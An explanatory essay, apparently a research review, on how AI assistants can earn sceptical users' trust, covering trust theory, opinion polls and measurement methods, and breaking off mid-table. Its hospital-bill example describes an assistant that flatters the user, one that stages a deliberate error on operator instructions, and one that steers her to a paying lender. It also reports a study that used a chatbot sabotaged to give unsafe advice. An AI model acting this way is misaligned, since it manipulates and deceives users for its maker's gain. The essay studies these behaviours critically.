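# Designing AI systems that earn the trust of sceptical users without manipulation or sycophancy

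## What does it mean to earn a sceptic's trust?

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. Some people take their tax questions and worries to a chatbot without much thought, while others distrust the software, the company that makes it or the sources behind its answers. Researchers who study trust began with workplaces and machinery such as autopilots, and they ask both what makes people more trusting and when people should be. The difficulty for designers is that a system can win over sceptics by pleasing or tricking them as well as by being good.

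Suppose a woman gets a $2,340 hospital bill after a night in the emergency department and thinks the hospital charged her twice for one blood test. She types the bill into an AI assistant and adds that she doesn't trust AI or the company behind the assistant, but her sister told her to try it. The assistant might reply in one of three ways.

One assistant presents evidence by pointing to two lines with the same billing code and date. It notes that a doctor may have repeated the test, in which case both charges could be right, and suggests that she ask the hospital for that night's test results and count them. It also says that without her insurance policy, it cannot work out whether the emergency fee is correct.

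Another flatters her without checking anything. It praises her sharp eye, agrees that the hospital overcharged her and adds that people with her instincts are rarely fooled.

The remaining reply includes a small, deliberate arithmetic error, followed by an apology and a correction. The company running the service has instructed the model to stage such an error early on because it expects wary users to warm to a system that admits mistakes. A few lines later, the reply recommends a payment plan from a lender that pays the company for each referral.

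Any of these could leave her trusting the assistant more, and on a questionnaire the three increases might look identical.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is the important part. The woman could pay for a test she never had, or wrongly accuse the hospital. If she had nothing to lose, trust would not be an issue. Trust is also different from predictability. The paper gives the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees can predict what he will do, but they won't risk bringing him bad news. A chatbot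 that agrees with everyone is predictable in a similarly unhelpful way.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the trusted party that would justify trust, and Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of candidates to three. Ability means skill within a particular domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. A party can have some of these qualities and lack others. The assistant that staged the slip may read hospital bills perfectly well, while its operator fails on benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues also allowed for a general propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before someone knows anything about the other party. A sceptical user may have little of this propensity, or may trust readily in general but have a particular grievance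 against AI companies.

Benevolence is a difficult concept to apply to software. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of several decades of research, used a version that suits machines better: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Judging purpose means judging the intentions of the people who built the machine rather than those of the machine itself.

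Lee and See also distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. The two often diverge. Someone too tired to phone the hospital may follow the assistant's advice while distrusting it, and someone who trusts it may phone anyway because calling is easy. Time pressure, workload, effort and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Operators who trusted themselves more than the machine, for example, tended to keep manual control. What users did is therefore poor evidence of what they felt, and vice versa.

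### Misuse, disuse and justified distrust

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See drew a graph of users' trust against the system's real capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match, so it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See used Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for the errors on either side, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation beyond its competence. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did this when a navigation system malfunctioned and nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused automated controllers.

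The right level of trust also differs from one function to the next. The assistant might be excellent at matching billing codes but bad at predicting what an insurer will cover, and a user with well-calibrated trust would rely on it only for the codes. Lee and See call this specificity. They advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", which for some sceptics and some systems means not trying to reduce the scepticism.

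On that graph, distrust means trusting a system less than it deserves, so it is always a mistake. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people cope with false statements from chatbots, calls this error "undertrust" instead, which leaves "distrust" for cases in which the doubter may be right. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat distrust as warranted when it stems from a system's real inability to do what the user depends on it for, and they count warranted distrust as a good outcome. The woman who meets the staged slip and the paid referral has good reason to be suspicious, and a designer who talked her out of it would harm her.

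Edwards and Sanoubari (2019), in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, argue that researchers should distinguish between believing a conversational system is faulty and believing it is trying to deceive. Accuracy figures address the first concern, but they won't reassure someone who accepts that the assistant reads her bills correctly and wants to know who else will see them.

### Trusting the assistant and trusting its maker

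That second worry is about a company, and Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) include the company in their account of trust in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They first respond to philosophers who regard trust in a machine as a category error, because trust involves expectations about motives and commitments, and software has neither. On this view, people can only rely on software. Manzini and colleagues accept that assistants lack motives, but they argue that people can trust a system in a derived sense, through the people who built and tested it. They also argue that mere reliance presupposes a regularity that complex, partly autonomous systems do not offer. This second argument seems weaker, because unpredictability makes reliance risky but doesn't obviously turn it into trust. The derived sense is enough for their account, though, because developers do have motives.

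On their account, users trust both the assistant and its developer, and expect both to be competent and aligned with the users' own values and interests. Trust in an assistant is justified if it can do the job and serves the user's interests, which requires a developer able and willing to build such an assistant. One of their examples shows why competence is not enough. A user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes. The product works as designed, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

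How could a user find out? Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three levels, because each has gaps that the others must fill:

- **Assistant design.** Developers test whether the assistant is safe and accurate. They also study what people come to believe while using it, since a friendly manner can suggest more competence than the system has. But some faults appear only after release, and an assistant that holds intimate information makes its users depend on the company's conduct as well as the product's.
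- **Organisational practice.** The company publishes documentation, sets up internal review, keeps its testers independent of its builders and monitors the product after release. Its claims should be precise enough for someone to prove them false. But the company has commercial aims of its own, has legitimate reasons to keep some things secret, and works in a field with few settled standards.
- **Third-party governance.** Auditors, regulators and professional bodies check the company's account and give users a route to redress. Even then, one firm may build the model and another the product, which blurs who should answer for a failure.

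Such evidence partly replaces trust, since the more a user can verify, the less she has to take on faith. Some uncertainty always remains.

This is a philosophical argument, not an experiment. All six of its authors worked at Google, which sells assistants of the kind they discuss, although the outside oversight they insist on is hardly convenient for a developer. In practice, evidence about a model also goes out of date, because companies can change the model without announcing it. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, list such updates among the outside decisions that alter a user's experience without her knowing. She may therefore learn little about the current version from an audit done months earlier.

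The woman with the bill will judge the system by what Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call trustworthiness cues, rather than by reading an audit. These cues are anything in a system that contributes to a judgement of trust, from an accuracy figure to the look of the page. Liao and Sundar consider a cue warranted if the maker uses it truthfully, if it is relevant to the system's real qualities and if it leads users to a level of trust that matches those qualities. They also favour "expensive" cues, such as certification by an established review board, which are harder to fake because they take the maker more effort. By these standards, the compliment fails on relevance, because a model can praise anyone's instincts whether or not it can read a bill. The staged slip fails on truthfulness, and it is easy to produce with one line of instructions. Pointing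 to two lines on her bill does better, because she can check them herself.

### Sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating users to please them rather than because the facts warrant it. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) define it by three necessary conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. The flattering reply meets all three, and would even if the hospital really had charged twice, because it gives no grounds for agreeing. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement don't count as sycophancy on their own.

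Measures of sycophancy can penalise a system for being considerate even when its verdict stays the same. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took comments from an online forum telling people that they had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to engage more considerately with the other person's view. The rewrites kept the original verdict in about 98% of cases, but common measures of social sycophancy scored them as markedly more sycophantic. Similarly, a crude detector will mark down a system that acknowledges why someone likes a poem but still calls the poem bad.

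Changing an answer because of something the user wrote is not sycophantic in itself either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as part of a broader process in which models revise their replies as new information arrives. If the woman adds that the nurse drew blood only once, the assistant should take the double charge more seriously.

*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to calling language models sycophantic. It argues that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, but a model has no interests to advance, so models are merely complacent and only the people who make and sell them can be sycophants. The objection is fair as far as motives go, but "because it pleases" is better read as a claim that the model behaves this way because its training favoured replies that people liked.

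Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, but the staged slip clearly does. It tells the woman nothing about how often the assistant errs or how reliably it corrects itself, and it works only as long as she believes the mistake is real.

### Three ways to change a model's manner

The slip came from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users usually never see. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on chosen examples, perhaps several thousand good answers to billing questions, which adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine its replies. In preference training, people, or often a second model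 standing in for them, compare or rate replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind that score highly. If raters enjoy compliments, replies that contain them can score highly, so a model can learn to flatter users without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

Instructions about a model's manner can also change the substance of what it says. When Isley and colleagues prompted models to be more receptive, the models could also become more deferential. Receptiveness rose without the added deference when the researchers first anchored each model to its own independent judgement.

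### When trust counts as earned

As a working criterion, a system earns trust when users trust it more because of the features that make it reliable, and would trust it less without them.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when a system's trustworthiness causes it. They use a polished interface to illustrate the distinction. Polish and accuracy often go together, since both cost money, but a user who trusts the polish will go on trusting the system if someone quietly makes its predictions worse. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's real quality, and measuring it again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

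Suppose an engineer replaces the assistant with a version that misreads billing codes. The woman who got the evidence looks at her bill, finds that the two lines don't match and trusts the assistant less. The compliment and the staged slip win as much trust as before, because neither depended on the assistant reading the bill correctly.

The result also depends on the user. Liao and Sundar describe people who take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content. If the woman is impressed by the billing codes and never looks at the bill, the swap will not change her trust, and the evidence reply will not have earned it. Conversely, a flattering assistant may happen to be accurate, in which case the trust its flattery produced does her no harm this time.

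Reliability in this criterion has to include whose interests the system serves. An assistant could read every code correctly and still steer her to the lender, and a test that only lowers the assistant's accuracy would not detect this. For her trust to meet the criterion, it would also have to fall when the company starts taking referral fees. She can react to the fees only if the company discloses them or an outside auditor finds and reports them.

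## Who distrusts conversational AI, and are they right to?

The woman with the hospital bill distrusts both AI and the company behind the assistant, and polls suggest that many people share each of these doubts. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people were wary of the technology and of the executives promoting it. A CNBC poll from the week before asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine executives. Most trusted none of them, as Wilkins reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (2026). Alex Karp of the data company Palantir did worst, with 81% choosing "don't trust", compared with 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him. Some respondents may hardly have heard of Nadella,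 so his low figure could partly reflect unfamiliarity rather than disapproval of his conduct.

### How the question changes the answer

Polls about AI in general often ask about worry, which is not the same as distrust, since a person may worry about AI because she thinks it works well enough to take her job. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited in June 2026. In 2021 the figures were 37% and 18%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has hardly changed since.

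Mentioning human oversight also makes people much more open to AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults. It found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. But respondents were generally open to AI doing both administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the work.

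Differences between countries are harder to establish, because national polls ask different things. In Britain, three in five people were not fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). In France, people trusted AI assistants more than they trusted politicians and members of the government (Chauvin, 2026, *Un sondage l'affirme : les Français ont plus confiance en leur IA*). The French result doesn't necessarily show a warmer attitude to AI, because it concerns assistants rather than companies and may only reflect how little the French trust politicians.

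*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Trust also depended partly on nationality. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found a similar split in the United States. People disliked AI companies and thought these companies had too much influence on lawmakers, but many regularly used AI, including for questions about health and budgeting.

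### Who the sceptics are

The evidence on age is mixed. Young adults are the Americans most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to McClain (2026) in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. But an experiment from spring 2024 found more distrust among older people. For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read short texts about scientific advances in linguistics, medicine and dating, either with AI or without it. Readers trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was wider among women, older people, and White and US-born respondents. The two results may be compatible, because a 25-year-old can expect AI to hurt her career and still trust a program that looks for cervical cancer in images, which was one of the advances in the experiment.

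Trust in AI also seems to vary with position at work. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI.

Trust may also depend on experience. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Students who used it more than once a week gave it 3.43 on average, and the rest gave it 2.85. A single survey cannot show whether frequent use builds trust or trust leads to frequent use.

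Students who said they understood how large language models work were more cautious, at 3.06 against 3.35 for the others. This second result is less certain because its p-value was .049, just under the usual cut-off of .05, and the researchers relied on the students' own estimates of their understanding. Computer science students did not differ significantly from the rest.

One postgraduate explained his caution in an interview. He had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

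### Reasons for distrust

Errors are also the main complaint among people who discuss AI online. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) collected 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Crowd workers labelled 2,690 posts, with five workers per post, and a language model then labelled the full set. It classed 31% as expressing trust, 26% as distrust, 1% as both and 41% as neither. Trust was modestly more common than distrust throughout the period. Writers who expressed either mostly drew on their own experience of using AI.

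The crowd workers also marked what each distrustful post was about. In a sample with about 1,000 such posts, most of the workers who had judged a post distrustful marked unreliability in 689 cases, incompetence in 563, opaqueness (secrecy about how the system uses data) in 114 and malevolence in 60.

These numbers probably understate suspicion of AI companies. The malevolence category covered beliefs about the AI's intentions rather than its maker's, and writers mentioned the companies more often in distrustful posts than in trusting ones. The forums also attract people who already use AI. One post classified as distrust complains that GPT-4 has suddenly become slow and keeps failing, which sounds more like a regular user frustrated by an outage than a sceptic. Companies have since replaced the models in these posts with far more capable ones, so the balance of complaints may have shifted.

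Privacy is a separate worry. About half of the Americans in Pew's health survey expected AI to make patients' information less secure. Hossain and colleagues analysed 17,012 app-store reviews of six chatbots and found that some reviewers of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek worried about where their data went. The researchers' software was poor at classifying abstract themes such as privacy, so the study doesn't show how common this worry is.

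The polls on executives and on companies' political influence are the clearest evidence that people suspect the maker's motives. The app reviews are weaker evidence. Of the reviews about advertising, 91% were negative, the highest share for any topic, but people can hate adverts without suspecting that an assistant's answers serve the advertisers.

Other people object to losing control. Among the healthcare tasks in Pew's survey, translating for patients was the most widely accepted use of AI, and deciding on insurance claims was the least. A patient whose claim is denied may have nobody to argue with, and the insurer saves money by denying it, so worries about control and motives probably overlap here.

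Some people distrust machines in personal matters. Nikolova and Angrisani found the smallest gap between AI and other science in medicine and the largest in dating, so high stakes alone do not explain the distrust. The AI text on dating described chatbots such as Replika, which people use as companions or romantic partners, while the comparison group read about a very different advance. Readers may have disliked the idea of a chatbot as a lover rather than any use of AI in dating. Still, about half of Pew's respondents expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors.

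### What a better manner can fix

An assistant's manner can address some of these reasons much better than others.

| Reason for distrust | What the assistant's manner can do | What manner cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Show its grounds and say where it is unsure | A lower error rate |
| Privacy | Ask only for details that the task requires | Limits on what the company stores and shares |
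| The maker's motives | Disclose payments and other conflicts of interest | An end to the conflict, or rules that contain it |
| Loss of control | Ask before acting and leave decisions to the user | Human review when an institution uses AI to decide someone's case |
| Machines in personal matters | Keep to the task and respect a wish to talk to a person | A person to talk to |

How an assistant behaves can do the most to address worries about control, since an assistant that asks before acting does give the user control. It can do the least about privacy, because the company decides what happens to the records, whatever the assistant promises. If a promise of discretion reassures a user while the company goes on selling her data, she trusts the assistant more for no good reason.

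It is also unclear whether a more human manner would win many people over. In the Edinburgh survey, perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of overall trust in ChatGPT, and human-likeness was not a significant predictor. But two-thirds of the students surveyed studied computer science, and other people may care more about manner.

Whether the doubters are right depends on what they doubt. Distrust over errors should vary with the task, and the students' mostly did. They trusted ChatGPT more for coding and summarising than for citations, which it was known to invent, although those who trusted its references most also tended to trust it most overall. It seems reasonable to withhold trust over privacy and motives until the company offers evidence that outsiders can check. The wish for a human doctor or partner may be a preference rather than a belief about the system,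 in which case no evidence of accuracy would count against it.

### Does scepticism protect people?

A sceptic might at least hope to be harder to mislead. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people how much they trusted AI, then showed each of them 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers in a range of styles, some with citations or formulas, others with sympathy or flattery. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

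| Trust in AI beforehand | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly trust | 5.78 | 4.61 | 1.17 |
| Somewhat trust | 5.12 | 4.80 | 0.32 |
| Neutral | 4.67 | 4.33 | 0.34 |
| Somewhat distrust | 4.40 | 3.86 | 0.54 |
| Strongly distrust | 3.60 | 3.65 | −0.05 |

People who already trusted AI were the most receptive to the misleading explanations. Both trusting groups rated wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale, and both distrustful groups rated them below it. The strongest believers marked wrong answers down more than anyone else, but their ratings started so high that they stayed well above the sceptics'.

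Much of the sceptics' protection came from rating everything lower. People who somewhat distrusted AI rated wrong answers 0.94 points lower than people who somewhat trusted it, but they also rated right answers 0.72 points lower. They could still tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas the strongly distrustful rated both about the same. Fan and colleagues call this a floor effect, meaning that the ratings had no room left to fall, but 3.6 is well above the bottom of a seven-point scale. Judging by the number of ratings, this group had only about five people, as did the group of strongest believers, so either group's result could be chance.

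If strong distrust does work this way, a person who doubts right and wrong answers equally avoids bad advice only by also rejecting good advice, an error that Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. If the assistant correctly spots a duplicate charge and the woman dismisses the warning, she pays for a blood test she never had.

How much a user loses by distrusting every answer depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it is right with probability *p* and the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Rejecting every answer is then better than accepting every answer only if a wrong answer does more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much harm as a right answer does good. In the experiment, a quarter of the answers were right, so the threshold was one third and blanket distrust was sensible. For an assistant that is right nine times in ten the threshold is 9, and for one right 99 times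 in 100 it is 99. A wrong answer about a drug dose might still exceed that threshold, but most wrong answers about a phone bill would not.

Knowing the subject seems to have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones more than their general attitude to AI did. After each rating, they gave their reason for it. When they cited their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. When they cited the explanation, as they did about two-thirds of the time, the averages were almost identical, at 4.59 and 4.53. Participants clearly trusted right answers more on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard ones. They also trusted wrong answers more on questions about biology, medicine and health, by an average of 5.10 to 4.76.

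Looking out for flattery would not have helped much either. The most persuasive misleading explanations mostly combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or formulas, and flattery and sympathy did worse than neutrality in most subjects. (Prior trust need not change the effect of flattery, or of factual argument, in the way it changed the effect of these explanations.)

At the end of the session, Fan and colleagues asked participants again how much they trusted AI. Three-quarters of the answers had been wrong, yet most participants gave the same reply as before. About one in ten had moved from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, and about as many had moved from neutral to somewhat trusting it.

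## How is a change in trust measured?

A single question about trust in AI, like the one Fan and colleagues used, is quick to ask, but the answer is hard to interpret. Someone who moves from "somewhat distrust" to "neutral" may now think that the system is more accurate or that its maker is more honest, or may just have enjoyed the conversation. Longer questionnaires separate some of these judgements. Researchers can also record what people do with a system's advice.

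### Questionnaires about the system

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust comes from research on robots, but its makers meant it to measure trust in people and software too. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how Ullman asked 92 people to sort 41 words connected with trust into groups. The groups fitted five qualities: reliability and competence, which make up performance trust, and ethics, transparency and benevolence, which make up moral trust. Participants rate a system on four words or short phrases for each quality. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20, including "dependable" and "skilled" for performance trust and "sincere" and "has goodwill" for moral trust.

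The woman with the hospital bill might rate an assistant high on performance trust because it reads billing codes well, and low on moral trust because a lender pays its maker. She can also answer "Does Not Fit" if she finds it absurd to call software kind. This option keeps meaningless ratings out of the average, but if sceptics choose it more often than other people, the moral trust score will come mostly from participants willing to describe a machine in moral terms.

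Malle and Ullman report that each of the five scores responded most to information about its own quality. For example, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than the other four. In most data, however, the scores rise and fall together, and statistical analyses usually separate only performance trust from moral trust. Even these two can be hard to separate in small samples. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a robot deliberately broke the trust of 14 people. Their moral trust fell significantly (p = .003) but their performance trust did not (p = .07), though it may have fallen by an amount too small to confirm with 14 people.

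The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −.95. Many later researchers therefore reversed the five distrust ratings and averaged all 12.

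Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust and distrust can be combined into a single score. They showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, which behaved well in some videos and badly in others. Trust and distrust correlated at only −.70, and a model with two factors fitted the answers much better than a model with one. The researchers recommend averaging the questionnaire's five distrust statements and seven trust statements separately.

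This matters a good deal for sceptics. Suppose a newcomer who knows nothing about chatbots averages 2 for both trust and distrust. A regular user relies on the same chatbot for poems but has caught it inventing references, and averages 5 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. The combined method gives both 3.67, although the newcomer needs information and the regular user needs the chatbot to stop inventing references. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the second factor could be an artefact, since people sometimes misread negatively worded statements. Still, researchers lose little by reporting two scores.

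Jian and colleagues also tested single words and did not report how they turned them into the 12 statements, according to reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires used with robots. Later tests are more reassuring. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Trust scores were between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation. But participants answered both sets of questions within minutes of each other, on similar seven-point scales, about a fictional system.

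None of these 12 statements mentions the company behind the system. A separate questionnaire by Körber (2019), printed in full in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), does include "The developers are trustworthy" and "The developers take my well-being seriously". For language models, *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents eight questions on qualities such as truthfulness, privacy and accountability. The researchers tested them on 752 people in Britain who already used such models, so it is unclear how well the questions work for people who avoid the models. Answers were similar enough for the researchers to recommend an overall score, but a designer worried about privacy should look at the privacy answer separately.

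### Authenticity and reactance

Some questionnaires are designed to explain why trust changes. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) measured perceived authenticity, the impression that a system is sincere, by asking people how far they agreed that the chatbot's messages "seemed insincere" or that it was "pretending something just to please its users", then reversing the scores. These statements measure an impression, so an assistant that successfully tricks people can score well. If the woman believes that the assistant's staged arithmetic slip was a real mistake, she may rate the assistant as highly authentic.

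Reactance is the irritation and counter-arguing that people show when they feel pushed. Sun and Wang measured irritation with words such as "annoyed" and "angry", and counter-arguing with statements such as "I found myself looking for flaws in the way information was presented". *Polite But Boring?* (2026) also asked whether a chatbot's message "threatened my freedom to choose". Its 158 participants imagined having a plan, such as buying a large television, and a chatbot told them to do something else. Blunt messages scored 2.75 for threat to freedom on a scale from 1 to 7, and polite ones scored 2.00.

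In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that try to persuade people, average anger was only 1.78 out of 7, and even the blunt messages scored well below the midpoint. When most people are barely annoyed to begin with, a gentler manner can't reduce their annoyance much, so a study may find no improvement only because the scale had no room for one.

### What people do with advice

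The simplest behavioural measure is how often people follow a system's advice. It can mislead, because a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and made a final prediction. Researchers can say the advice changed someone's answer only if the final answer differs from the first.

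When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose the woman first estimates that she owes the hospital $2,300. The assistant's estimate is $2,100, and she settles on $2,150. She has moved $150 of the $200 between her estimate and the assistant's, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

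The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If her first estimate had been $2,110 and her final one $2,090, the weight would be 2, although she would have moved only $20. If she had started at exactly $2,100, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers have to decide beforehand how to treat such cases, because a few extreme values can distort an average.

A higher weight is not necessarily better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of how pathologists use AI estimates, cites 0.5 as a generally rational weight for advice that is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. That makes sense if the adviser and the person are about equally accurate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a way to generalise this. If *w* is the weight, *w*/(1 − *w*) is how precise the person thinks the advice is relative to her own estimate. Precision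 here is the inverse of the variance of the errors. A weight of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, and the woman's 0.75 gives a ratio of 3. Her weight is right if the assistant's estimates really are three times as precise as hers, and their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. If the assistant's estimates are only as precise as hers, she has relied on them too much.

Economists often measure trust with an investment game. One player receives, say, $10 and may send any part of it to a second player. The organiser triples whatever she sends, and the second player decides how much to return. If she sends $6, the second player gets $18. She ends with $13 if he returns half and $4 if he returns nothing. The amount she sends reflects her willingness to be vulnerable, which is part of Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, though some people send money out of generosity. The game is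 poorly suited to measuring trust in chatbots, because a chatbot has no use for the money.

People can also show trust by coming back. Sun and Wang asked participants whether they intended to continue using the chatbot, but stating an intention commits them to nothing. A stronger test would let people choose between assistants for a task with a cash bonus, or record who returned a week later. Even then, a user may return because she enjoys the conversation, and Yankouskaya and colleagues note that people sometimes keep relying on systems they judge untrustworthy when they have no alternative.

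### When stated trust and behaviour part

A study of cybersecurity advice observed people doing this. For *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), Lit, Crowder and colleagues recruited 15 people who were not security professionals and told them they were testing a new chatbot. Participants used it to complete five tasks in setting up a work laptop, such as choosing a password and configuring a firewall. For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had fine-tuned to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters.

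Eight participants followed all the bad advice they received and four followed some of it. In total, participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks by following bad advice. Four gave the chatbot very low trust ratings but still completed the task. One of them had no experience of firewalls and so followed the chatbot's instructions for changing one, despite admitting to "little confidence in their correctness". Another said they disliked AI, then opened two network ports that the chatbot should have told people to leave alone.

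Conversely, one participant rated the chatbot 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness when it advised against encrypting the drive, but encrypted a folder anyway. Others raised their ratings because the chatbot directed them to the right settings menu, even though it then told them to choose an unsafe setting. A trust rating can therefore reflect the parts of the advice that users can check, even when the parts they can't check are harmful.

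Participants were more likely to comply than they would be at home because they could not search the internet, were told to act on the chatbot's advice, and were using a laptop that was not theirs. But the researchers may have understated the gap between trust and behaviour. When a participant gave the middle rating of 3, the researchers classified it as trust or distrust partly by what that participant had done, which made stated trust and behaviour more likely to agree.

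*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) also found that stated trust and behaviour diverged, but no humans took part. The researchers had one copy of a language model try to win the trust of another copy, using 24 variations on small talk, invented shared histories and instructions to trust. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old.

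The researchers then measured the second copy's trust in three ways. It answered a psychological questionnaire about trust between partners, with questions such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?". It played investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Finally, the researchers gave it an argument against an answer it would normally give and recorded whether it changed that answer. The argument was the same whichever method came before it, so any difference in persuasion came from the attempt to build trust.

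The methods that raised questionnaire scores the most did not generally have the greatest effect on behaviour. Correlations between the questionnaire and the two kinds of behaviour ranged from 0.13 to −0.54, whereas two different tests of persuasion correlated at 0.88. Every type of method still made the models easier to persuade, and some made them claim much more trust. We can infer little about people from this result, but it is a warning to developers who use a language model as a simulated user, because the trust the model reports may not predict what it will do.

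### More reliance or better reliance?

If a sceptic says she trusts an assistant more and follows its advice more often, researchers still need to know whether she follows it when she should.

A hypothetical assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. For each question, a sceptic either accepts its answer or rejects it and works out her own, which is right half the time. At first she accepts 40 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The developers then try two ways of tuning the assistant's manner, A and B, without changing its answers.

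| | Before tuning | Tuning A | Tuning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Answers followed overall | 45% | 76% | 88% |
| Joint accuracy of user and assistant | 67.5% | 82% | 76% |
| Rate of following right answers minus rate of following wrong ones | 25 points | 57.5 points | −2.5 points |

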